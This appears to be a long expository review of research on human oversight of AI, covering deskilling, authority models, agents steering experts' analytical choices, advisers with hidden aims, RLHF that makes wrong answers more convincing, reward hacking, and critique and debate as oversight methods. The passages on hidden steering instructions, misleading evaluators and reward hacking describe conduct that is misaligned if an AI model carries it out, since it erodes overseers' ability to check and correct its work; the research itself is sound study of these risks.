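Skill takes longer to rebuild than attention, which can return after a rest or a fright. Loss of skill is also harder to measure, because researchers have to see how people perform without the machine. Colonoscopy gives them a natural way to do this. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In pooled trials, the rate was about eight percentage points higher when an AI tool marked suspicious spots on the screen.

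Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Once the tool was introduced, the date determined whether doctors used it. The study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the tool. The detection rate in unaided examinations fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

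This was a before-and-after comparison, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the season, changes in the patients or a wider trend could explain the fall. The later patients were somewhat younger, and more of them were men. Age and sex both affect how common adenomas are, but after adjusting for them the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detection. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported that the detection rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. A problem at one clinic is therefore unlikely to explain it.

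The harm to patients is uncertain. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, about 0.06, and slightly more cancers, eight compared with six. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline in finding either, but they suggest the doctors mainly missed less advanced growths.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over 28 years, so a change of habit seems more likely. A doctor used to the tool marking suspicious spots may search the screen less actively when the tool is off. Budzyń and colleagues describe the result as an effect on behaviour. If they are right, reminders might reverse it quickly, though they would not quickly restore a lost skill.

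A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no detectable change in either group's rate between the periods before and after the tool was used.

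The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian measure leaves out growths under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The tool also made no detectable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they used it, so they had probably not come to depend on it. And the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Its results are compatible with a 24% fall in the experienced doctors' odds of detection, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

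Some evidence suggests that AI can even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with an AI tool did better in their later independent work than doctors who had trained without one. They studied only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. AI may weaken unaided detection among experienced doctors, but nobody has yet shown that it does so regularly.

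### Learning to code with an assistant

A beginner who relies on AI may never acquire the skill that an experienced doctor risks losing. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this possibility in a randomised trial through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. All could search the web, and half could also ask an AI assistant to write the complete solution. The assistant was built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

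The group with AI scored 17% lower, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, and was not significantly faster. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors and smallest on questions about reading code. During the tasks, programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with it. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned to debug by working out how to fix these errors.

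Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on what people asked the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to find or check their errors averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, and were nearly as fast as those who had delegated everything. Two others had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the most curious or able programmers may have asked better questions.

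The trial lasted about an hour, while skills develop over months or years. The participants did not need to know Trio for a job, and they took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it could not measure what they would remember later. Shen and Tamkin also did not compare the assistant with help from a colleague, which might also have reduced learning. They expect newer coding agents, which write and run programs with much less input from the user, to impair learning more. This is plausible, but their trial did not test it.

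A larger obstacle to research is that performance with AI hides how much people have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask an AI for help only in the second. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. They had performed better with the AI than they could alone. The difference between the groups may partly reflect who chose to ask, but an employer who sees only assisted work still has difficulty judging what people can do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that the datasets with millions of records of AI use don't measure learning, and that the experiments that do have at most about a thousand participants.

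These studies tested how well people found polyps, understood code or solved puzzles without AI. They did not measure oversight directly, since none tested whether people noticed an AI's mistakes while using it. The two abilities probably overlap, because a doctor who misses a polyp with the tool off would presumably also miss it if the tool were on and failed to mark it. But a doctor who had lost some unaided skill might still have learned where the tool tends to fail.

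### How agent design adds to the problem

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI wears down the attention and skill needed to oversee it, and that current agent design makes this worse.

In Mitchell and colleagues' argument, a developer who uses a coding agent wants to finish a program but must also judge whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can review them properly, so the developer takes shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developer gradually loses track of the program and gets less practice at programming. By the time something goes wrong, they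 no longer understand the code well enough to repair it.

AI systems add a second feedback loop through training, because developers often use people's approval as a sign of success. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which make careful checking less likely. A system might even learn which failures its users tend to miss. This could happen without anyone intending it, as long as developers reward approval when they want correct work that somebody has checked.

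The permission-prompt study supports the first part of the argument, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands and missed more as the prompts accumulated. Approval would also be a poor training signal, because 86% of the testers approved a command they should have stopped. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker, and comes partly from users' own accounts of losing focus and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither shows that people who supervise agents become permanently worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a potential one, and give no example of it in a deployed agent.

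Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Yet experienced Claude Code users have shifted from approving steps to interrupting, which suggests that people do adapt, though not necessarily that they catch more errors.

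Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these would help, but point out that using an explanation takes the same attention and judgement that are in short supply. A third objection is that well-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences cannot produce them if the people giving the preferences are no longer checking properly. That reply is weaker against training that doesn't depend on tired users' approval, such as training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

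### Which lost skills still matter

One could accept all this evidence and still argue that some skills are no longer worth keeping. Accounting software took over most of accountants' arithmetic and gave them more time for tax strategy, and few people would want them to go back. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz, and expect that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less as AI tools spread. But they consider debugging, reading code and understanding concepts more important, because people need these skills to supervise AI.

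To judge whether a skill is dispensable, it helps to ask whether someone would need it to notice the machine's errors or to take over when it fails. An accountant who is slow at long division can still see that a tax return leaves out half the client's income. But a doctor must be able to spot adenomas unaided to find the ones the tool misses, so that skill becomes dispensable only if the tool stops missing adenomas that the doctor could have found.

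The test is harder to apply when people learn one skill by practising another. Programmers may soon not need to write code for their jobs, but if they learn to debug by making and fixing their own mistakes, those who never write code may not learn to check it. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand. The results of the two participants who let the assistant write everything and then scored 86% hint that study can replace practice, but two people are too few to establish it.

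A machine could also do the checking. The automated check did so much better than the testers on dangerous commands that there seems little reason for every user to keep practising the skill. But someone still has to find out what the automated check misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and the improvements that followed cut its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. This work takes more expertise than answering permission prompts, but it needs far fewer people.

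Those few would have to keep their skills while most users lose theirs. Some evidence suggests they might. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice generally improved more slowly. The pattern did not appear among users who had qualified for two elite competitions, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the university contest ICPC. They may have used AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. But qualifying for these competitions requires solving problems without AI, so the qualifiers may simply be people who already practised that way.

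## How the machine comes to decide while a person keeps the final say

An alert and skilled person can also lose control of a decision to someone who knows more about it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how this happens between bosses and subordinates in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Other economists have since added an AI system to Aghion and Tirole's model.

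### Why the better informed tend to decide

Suppose a manager has the right to choose a company's next project, and a subordinate has studied the possible projects. Some would be disastrous, so a manager who knows nothing about them won't pick one at random and can only do nothing or accept the subordinate's proposal. If the two want roughly the same things, the proposal is probably better than doing nothing, so the manager accepts it. The subordinate then has real authority over the choice, although the manager keeps formal authority.

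The manager can regain real authority by studying the projects too, but a manager with twenty subordinates doesn't have time to study every proposal and will approve most of them on trust. The formal right to decide still has some value, because a manager who suspects that a proposal benefits only the subordinate can refuse it. But an uninformed manager who refuses has nothing better to propose. A radiologist who can't see the bleed that an AI tool reports is in much the same position.

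### A recruiter with an AI tool

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to a company that can give the final decision to either a worker or an AI. One of their examples is a hiring manager with an AI that filters job applicants. For each vacancy, one candidate is best for the company and another is the recruiter's own favourite. The model uses these symbols:

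- *B* is what the company gains from hiring its best candidate, and *b* is what the recruiter gains from hiring their favourite.
- α is the fraction of *B* that the company still gets if the recruiter's favourite is hired. β is the fraction of *b* that the recruiter still gets if the company's best candidate is hired. The closer both are to 1, the more the two sides agree.
- *E* is the AI's capability, meaning the chance that it finds out what each candidate is worth. If it does, it recommends the company's best candidate.
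- *e* is the recruiter's effort, measured as the chance that they find this out themselves, and *g*(*e*) is what the effort costs them.

Hiring nobody is worth zero to both sides, and a random choice is worse. The company first decides who has the final say. The recruiter then chooses how hard to work. Whichever side lacks the final say reports what it has found, and the other side makes the hiring decision.

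A recruiter with the final say expects a payoff of *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*), where *g*(*e*) is the burden of effort. With probability *e* they learn enough to hire their favourite. Otherwise they accept the AI's recommendation if there is one, since β*b* is better than nothing. More effort makes the recruiter more likely to get *b* and less likely to rely on the AI, which is worth *E*β*b* on average. The net benefit of each extra unit of effort is therefore (1 − *E*β)*b*, and the recruiter works until the burden of the next unit would exceed that.

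If *b* = 1 and effort costs *e*²/2, the next unit of effort costs *e*, so the recruiter chooses *e* = 1 − *E*β. With β = 0.8, the recruiter's effort is 1 − 0.4 = 0.60 for an AI with *E* = 0.5 and 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 for one with *E* = 0.9. The table shows the results for 1,000 vacancies. Its last column shows what the results with the better AI would have been if the recruiter had kept effort at 0.60.

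| Per 1,000 vacancies, recruiter has the final say | *E* = 0.5 | *E* = 0.9 | *E* = 0.9, effort unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's effort | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Recruiter hires their own favourite | 600 | 280 | 600 |
| Recruiter accepts the AI's recommendation | 200 | 648 | 360 |
| Nobody hired | 200 | 72 | 40 |
| AI's share of the choices made | 25% | 70% | 38% |

The AI's share of the choices rises from 25% to about 70%, although the recruiter still has the final say on every vacancy. The improvement in the AI explains only the rise from 25% to 38%. The rest comes from the recruiter choosing to work less, because the AI now supplies an acceptable candidate 90% of the time and extra work gains the recruiter little.

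Formal authority still makes some difference. If the AI had the final say, the recruiter's effort would be 1 − *E*, or 0.10 with the better AI. When the recruiter has the final say, their effort is 0.28, because they can use what they learn to hire their favourite over the company's. This motive disappears if the recruiter wants exactly what the company wants (β = 1), and effort is then 1 − *E* whoever has the final say. In this model, a recruiter who fully shares the AI's aims has the least reason to do their own research.

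### When a less reliable AI is worth more

A company might therefore do better with a worse AI. Suppose α = 0.9, so that the recruiter's favourite is worth 90% as much to the company as its best candidate. Without an AI, the recruiter's effort is 1 and the company gets 0.90*B* per vacancy. With *E* = 0.2 it gets about 0.79*B*, and with *E* = 0.5 only 0.74*B*, because the recruiter cuts back effort by more than the AI makes up for. At *E* = 0.9 the company is back at 0.90*B*, and it gains from the AI only above that level.

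Athey and colleagues conclude that if people's effort responds strongly to the AI's quality, a company may choose a less reliable AI even when a more reliable one is available. They also describe an "antagonistic AI", which sometimes recommends candidates the recruiter particularly dislikes. If such recommendations lowered the AI's average value to the recruiter from 0.8 to 0.5, the recruiter's effort at *E* = 0.9 would rise from 0.28 to 0.55. The company would have to weigh the extra effort against the bad recommendations that the recruiter still accepted.

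These conclusions depend a lot on how hard the person would work alone. The worked case assumes a recruiter who, without an AI, would find a good candidate for every vacancy, so help can only reduce their effort. A lower *b* gives the recruiter less reason to work. With the same α and β, if the recruiter alone would succeed in fewer than about 58% of vacancies, every improvement in the AI benefits the company, even after the recruiter cuts back. If the AI never failed, the company would let it decide. Choosing a weaker AI makes sense only when the AI is not yet good enough to work alone and the person is good enough that their effort is worth preserving.

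### Testing the effort prediction on recruiters

Athey and colleagues describe the worker as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel" and leave things to the AI. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI recommendations. Dell'Acqua randomly varied the quality of the AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and followed its recommendations more often, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts. They were also less accurate than recruiters with the worse AI.

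The fall in accuracy is more striking than the fall in time spent, because someone with a dependable assistant may need less time. In the model, a better AI can lower the quality of the final choices but doesn't have to, so the experiment suggests that these recruiters reduced their effort by more than the AI's improvement justified. The effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, which also fits the model, since their effort had more to add. But recruiters have less reason to work hard in an experiment than when filling a real vacancy, so they may have relied on the AI more readily than they would at work.

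Experts can scrutinise an AI's work more than novices do. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying expertise in data science used the same AI agent on a large US company's assessment for job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and scrutinised the agent's output, accepting that they would finish less. The study is small, and the participants chose how much to delegate. It compared experts with novices using the same agent, while Dell'Acqua compared recruiters using AIs of different quality, so both results could be true.

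The model simplifies oversight in several ways. It assumes that the recruiter knows exactly how capable the AI is, although reviewers at work rarely see enough outcomes to judge this. In its basic version, the AI either finds the company's best candidate or recommends nobody, so it never confidently recommends the wrong person. The recruiter also decides how hard to work before seeing the recommendation, whereas most reviewers see the AI's draft first. The candidates are given from the start, so nobody has to decide whom to consider or what makes one better than another. Making those decisions can give an AI control even when it has no better information than the person, as a recent trial with data analysts showed.

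### Fifty analysts and a coin

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people who hand their work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professionals trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and then recommended whether to expand or end it.

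The cooperative's board wanted to expand the programme if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had not defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical decisions that each analyst had to make:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost
- whether to compare farms' results directly, with statistical adjustments, or compare how their results had changed over time
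- whether to estimate the effect on all members or only on the farms that had enrolled
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

Each decision had two defensible options. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent could not falsify data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know the agent had an assigned preference.

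The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so they would have matched it about half the time even if they had ignored it. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined the outcome of 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analysts would have made the same choice either way, and the agent matched half of those by chance.

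The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *现实版“思想钢印”！*, reports that the rate ranged from 81% (which farms to include) to 92% (how to measure productivity). In one case it describes, an analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. Claude wrote the code for the plan, then argued for a different choice on two of the four decisions, and the analyst agreed to use its recommendation.

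Few analysts had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. In the 38 cases where one had, the analyst changed their mind 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% of the time if it agreed. The sample is small, but the difference is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

An employer who read the analysts' explanations would have little idea how much the agent had contributed. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, and they were not simply hiding the agent's role. The survey asked why they had preferred one option, and someone persuaded by an argument will naturally give that argument as the reason.

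Some of the analysts may have gone along because the choice didn't seem to matter. If two options are equally defensible, accepting either is no mistake, and there is little reason to spend half an hour deciding between them. This makes the analysts' behaviour easier to defend, but they still don't control the result, because four choices that each seem unimportant can together decide what the board hears.

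### The effect on the final recommendation

The coin also determined which final recommendation the agent favoured, but this had a weaker direct effect. 新智元 reports that 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069). If the agent's preference made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about 7% of such trials. The agent also seemed to make people 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result was even less certain (*p* = 0.110).

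Once an analyst had an estimate, the board's 3–4% threshold largely determined whether they recommended expanding or ending the programme. The agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of these recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. The result does fit the task, since each of the four decisions could move the estimate by several percentage points.

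KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Planning an analysis after seeing early results can make noise look like a finding. This is a reason for caution about the borderline effects, but late registration could hardly have produced a difference of 72 points.

The trial's other limits affect how far its results apply. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary coding agent. The analysts did a single task on invented data and knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience as analysts. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, but with 50 people the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. The trial also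 did not test whether a persuasive colleague would have had as much influence, so some of the effect may come from hearing one good argument early, whoever makes it.

### Better work under less control

Taking the agent away might have given the analysts more control but worse results. The researchers compared the 50 analysts with 11 who worked without AI. Graders found serious errors in method or code in three of the 50 analyses done with the agent and six of the 11 done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without.

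According to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so the comparison was not randomised. People who avoid AI tools may differ in skill or working habits. The gap in error rates is probably too large to be due to chance, but the agent may account for only part of it. The coin flips, by contrast, were random, so the evidence that the agent influenced the analysts is much stronger than the evidence that it improved their work.

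The agent could have improved the analysts' work while also influencing their choices. It could prevent coding errors and also settle questions that have no right answer. The better it was at preventing errors, the more reason the analysts had to listen to it on those other questions, even though its preferences there were set by a coin flip.

This goes beyond Aghion and Tirole's account, in which control moves to whoever has better information. The agent had no information showing that yield per hectare was the better measure. It had done the work and had an argument ready, which was apparently enough to shift control. A machine can therefore gain effective control without an expertise gap, though a gap makes this easier.

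### Options, framing and defaults

KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, a bias that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, in which the first figure people hear pulls their later estimates towards it.

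An AI can also influence a decision by choosing which options a person sees. Suppose a hiring tool reduces 200 applicants to five, and a recruiter interviews the five and picks one. The recruiter can't pick any of the 195 applicants the tool removed, even if they would have liked one of them best. An override rate doesn't capture this limit because it measures only what people do with the options they see, so a recruiter who rejects the tool's top-ranked candidate half the time may still appear to be exercising vigorous oversight.

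How an analyst defines and measures the question can have as much influence. Suppose an analysis like the farming one starts from an estimated gain of 3%, and each of four defensible choices moves the estimate up or down by one point. The board will expand the programme if the estimate is at least 4%. If coin flips settled all four choices, the estimate would reach 4% about 31% of the time. Someone who set two of the choices and left the other two to chance could raise that probability to 75% or cut it to zero. The person who signs the report would find no errors, because the calculation is correct and the threshold is correctly applied.

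A default determines what happens if the person does nothing. In Athey and colleagues' model, when the recruiter has the final say, the company hires the AI's candidate only if the recruiter accepts. A company could instead let the tool send an offer at midnight unless the recruiter objects. The recruiter could still refuse, but if they were too busy to respond, the company would hire the candidate instead of leaving the post empty. Choosing this default would shift control to the tool before the recruiter had seen any candidates.

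AI agents make many small choices as they work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI classifier to list the decisions in each and attribute them to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and which approach to take, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took around ten actions per instruction on average.

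This division of labour seems sensible and suggests that people still set the direction, but the 70% figure depends on how the classifier counts a plan that the agent suggests and the user accepts. In the farming trial, an analyst who agreed to measure yield per hectare had formally made a planning decision, though a coin toss had often determined which one. Execution decisions can also matter more than they seem to. A programmer who asks for a report on late payments has decided what to build, but the agent may decide whether "late" means one day or thirty.

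### Hidden aims and shared preferences

The farming agent argued for defensible options, but people may also fail to notice when an AI steers them towards bad ones. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones, and some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse one.

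Those advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, the share who did so rose by up to 38 percentage points. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called the advisers helpful, not far below the 87% to 98% for a neutral adviser. People may take less care over an imaginary fitness tracker than over a real purchase. Even so, a company that asked its staff whether they found an AI helpful would learn very little about whose aims the AI was serving.

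An AI can favour one side without hidden instructions. KIberblick reports that in the researchers' farming analysis, an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents analysing identical numbers reached different conclusions when the topic changed. They were most likely to report an effect when it fit their prior beliefs about the topic, and least likely when it conflicted with them. An agent's analysis may therefore reflect a preference that nobody chose and that the person relying on the analysis has never seen.

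In the trial, a coin flip decided which option each agent favoured, so the agents' influence would tend to average out across many analysts. Ordinary users of the same model, however, would mostly hear the same preference. If ten teams studied the same question independently and each was equally likely to choose either of two methods, the chance that all ten would choose the same one would be about 0.2%. If every team consulted an agent that favoured the same method, and followed it 86% of the time as the trial's analysts did, the chance would be about 22%. An agent not instructed to persuade would probably have less influence, but anyone who treated the teams' agreement as ten separate judgements would still be counting the agent's preference several times.

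## Judging work the reviewer could not have produced

The farming analysts let an agent settle choices they could have judged themselves, since all the options were standard methods in their field. A reviewer who could not have produced the work is in a weaker position. For example, an amateur watching a top chess engine play a grandmaster can be almost certain that the engine will win, but can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as the engine.

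The amateur's certainty comes from ratings. Under chess's Elo system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point. That is about 0.09 for a 400-point gap and 0.01 for an 800-point gap. Ratings reflect past results, so the amateur can use them without understanding how the engine plays.

Suppose the amateur may veto any of the engine's moves, and the engine gives up a rook for no visible gain. This could be a brilliant sacrifice or, much more rarely, a fault in the program, and the amateur can't tell which. If the amateur vetoes every move they can't explain, the grandmaster will probably win, because the engine's strength comes from moves an amateur would not have chosen, and the amateur will tend to veto the best of these.

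The amateur can still check that every move is legal and that the final position is checkmate. But few tasks are as easy to judge by their results as chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning, a game ends within hours and a loss does little harm. A government that follows an AI's advice on pensions may wait 30 years to learn whether the advice was good. The amateur's prediction also assumes that the engine will keep playing to win. If someone had programmed it to lose one particular match, the amateur could not tell from its record.

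### When checking is easier than producing

Some work is much easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but a reviewer who is given 89 and 97 can check them with one multiplication.

A claim that something does not exist is hard to confirm. If an AI tool reports that a program has no security flaws, a reviewer can refute the report by finding one flaw, but can confirm it only by looking everywhere a flaw could be, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. An all-clear on a head scan has the same problem. Other judgments, such as whether a research question deserves three years of funding, are hard to check because nobody has a definite test for them.

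Thorough checking can also take longer than doing the work. In one version of Huang and colleagues' model, the chance of catching an error is 1 − e^(−α*s*), where *s* is the effort spent on checking and α is the worker's skill at it. If ten minutes of checking would catch half of all errors, the next ten would catch half of the rest, and catching 99% would take about 66 minutes. A reviewer who could have done the job in an hour would save no time by checking it that carefully.

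Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who questions an AI over several rounds. The paper's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 30% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 40% of the time, and all five of five rounds at most about 1% of the time. But these limits have to hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones. If the AI's answers steer the person towards questions that a false claim can survive, extra rounds help much less.

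### Training on the approval of people who can't check

A check can become less reliable once developers train a model to pass it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Mitchell and colleagues warned that such training may reward errors that people fail to notice.

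*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small model answered questions about passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, though the passage would take about 15 minutes to read. In the other, a model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one.

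RLHF raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many outputs were correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
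| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so they had not become lazier. But the models had become better at inventing plausible evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious bugs in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts. The code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. It also never showed the passages to the reward model. The answering model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could earn a higher reward only by making its answers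 sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full passages and a newer model that could process them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original set-up. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two set-ups. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was part of the design, because human evaluators often lack it too.

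The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people, but better evidence of what happens when the source of the reward cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Human raters who have much less expertise than the AI can be in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the passage.

Training has also gone wrong in real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it had made the model so flattering that it was unreliable. Chandna and colleagues accept that models in use have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on feedback from ordinary users, which differs from ratings by hired annotators.

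### Giving the judge a critic

Most methods of scalable oversight try to give the judge more information. In critique, the judge sees an answer along with a second AI's account of what is wrong with it. This works only if the critic finds real flaws and the judge can recognise them once they are pointed out. If the critic says that a line of code divides by zero, a programmer can run the code to check. But if the critic says that a proof misapplies a theorem the judge has never heard of, the judge can only decide which AI to believe.

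AI critiques have helped human judges in at least one early experiment. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites 2022 research in which people found more flaws in text summaries when they had an AI's help.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can keep a judge reliable while a model is trained to win the judge's approval. The judge was a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the model in training soon outperformed it. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote a solution and then, as critic, argued against it. The judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

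Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed stable for much longer when a critic was added. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy then held up, which matters more because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

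The critic helped only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much it could write. In early runs without a limit, the judge favoured length, so the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, including those the solver had got right. A limit of 150 words or less prevented this but left less room for explanation. Kenton and colleagues expect a critic to learn to exploit the judge unless developers take such precautions.

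The judge in this experiment was an AI that had to assess only the final answer, not the reasoning. A human judge might be less swayed by long critiques, or might stop reading them. Kenton and colleagues also cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that without training, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Debate in front of human judges

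In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and the judge reads the exchange before choosing one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, expected it to be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The judge then only has to follow the point on which the debaters disagree, rather than master the whole subject. This works if a debater can spot the other's false claim and explain why it is false in terms the judge understands. If both debaters make the same mistake, or cooperate to deceive the judge, the debate won't reveal the error or the deception.

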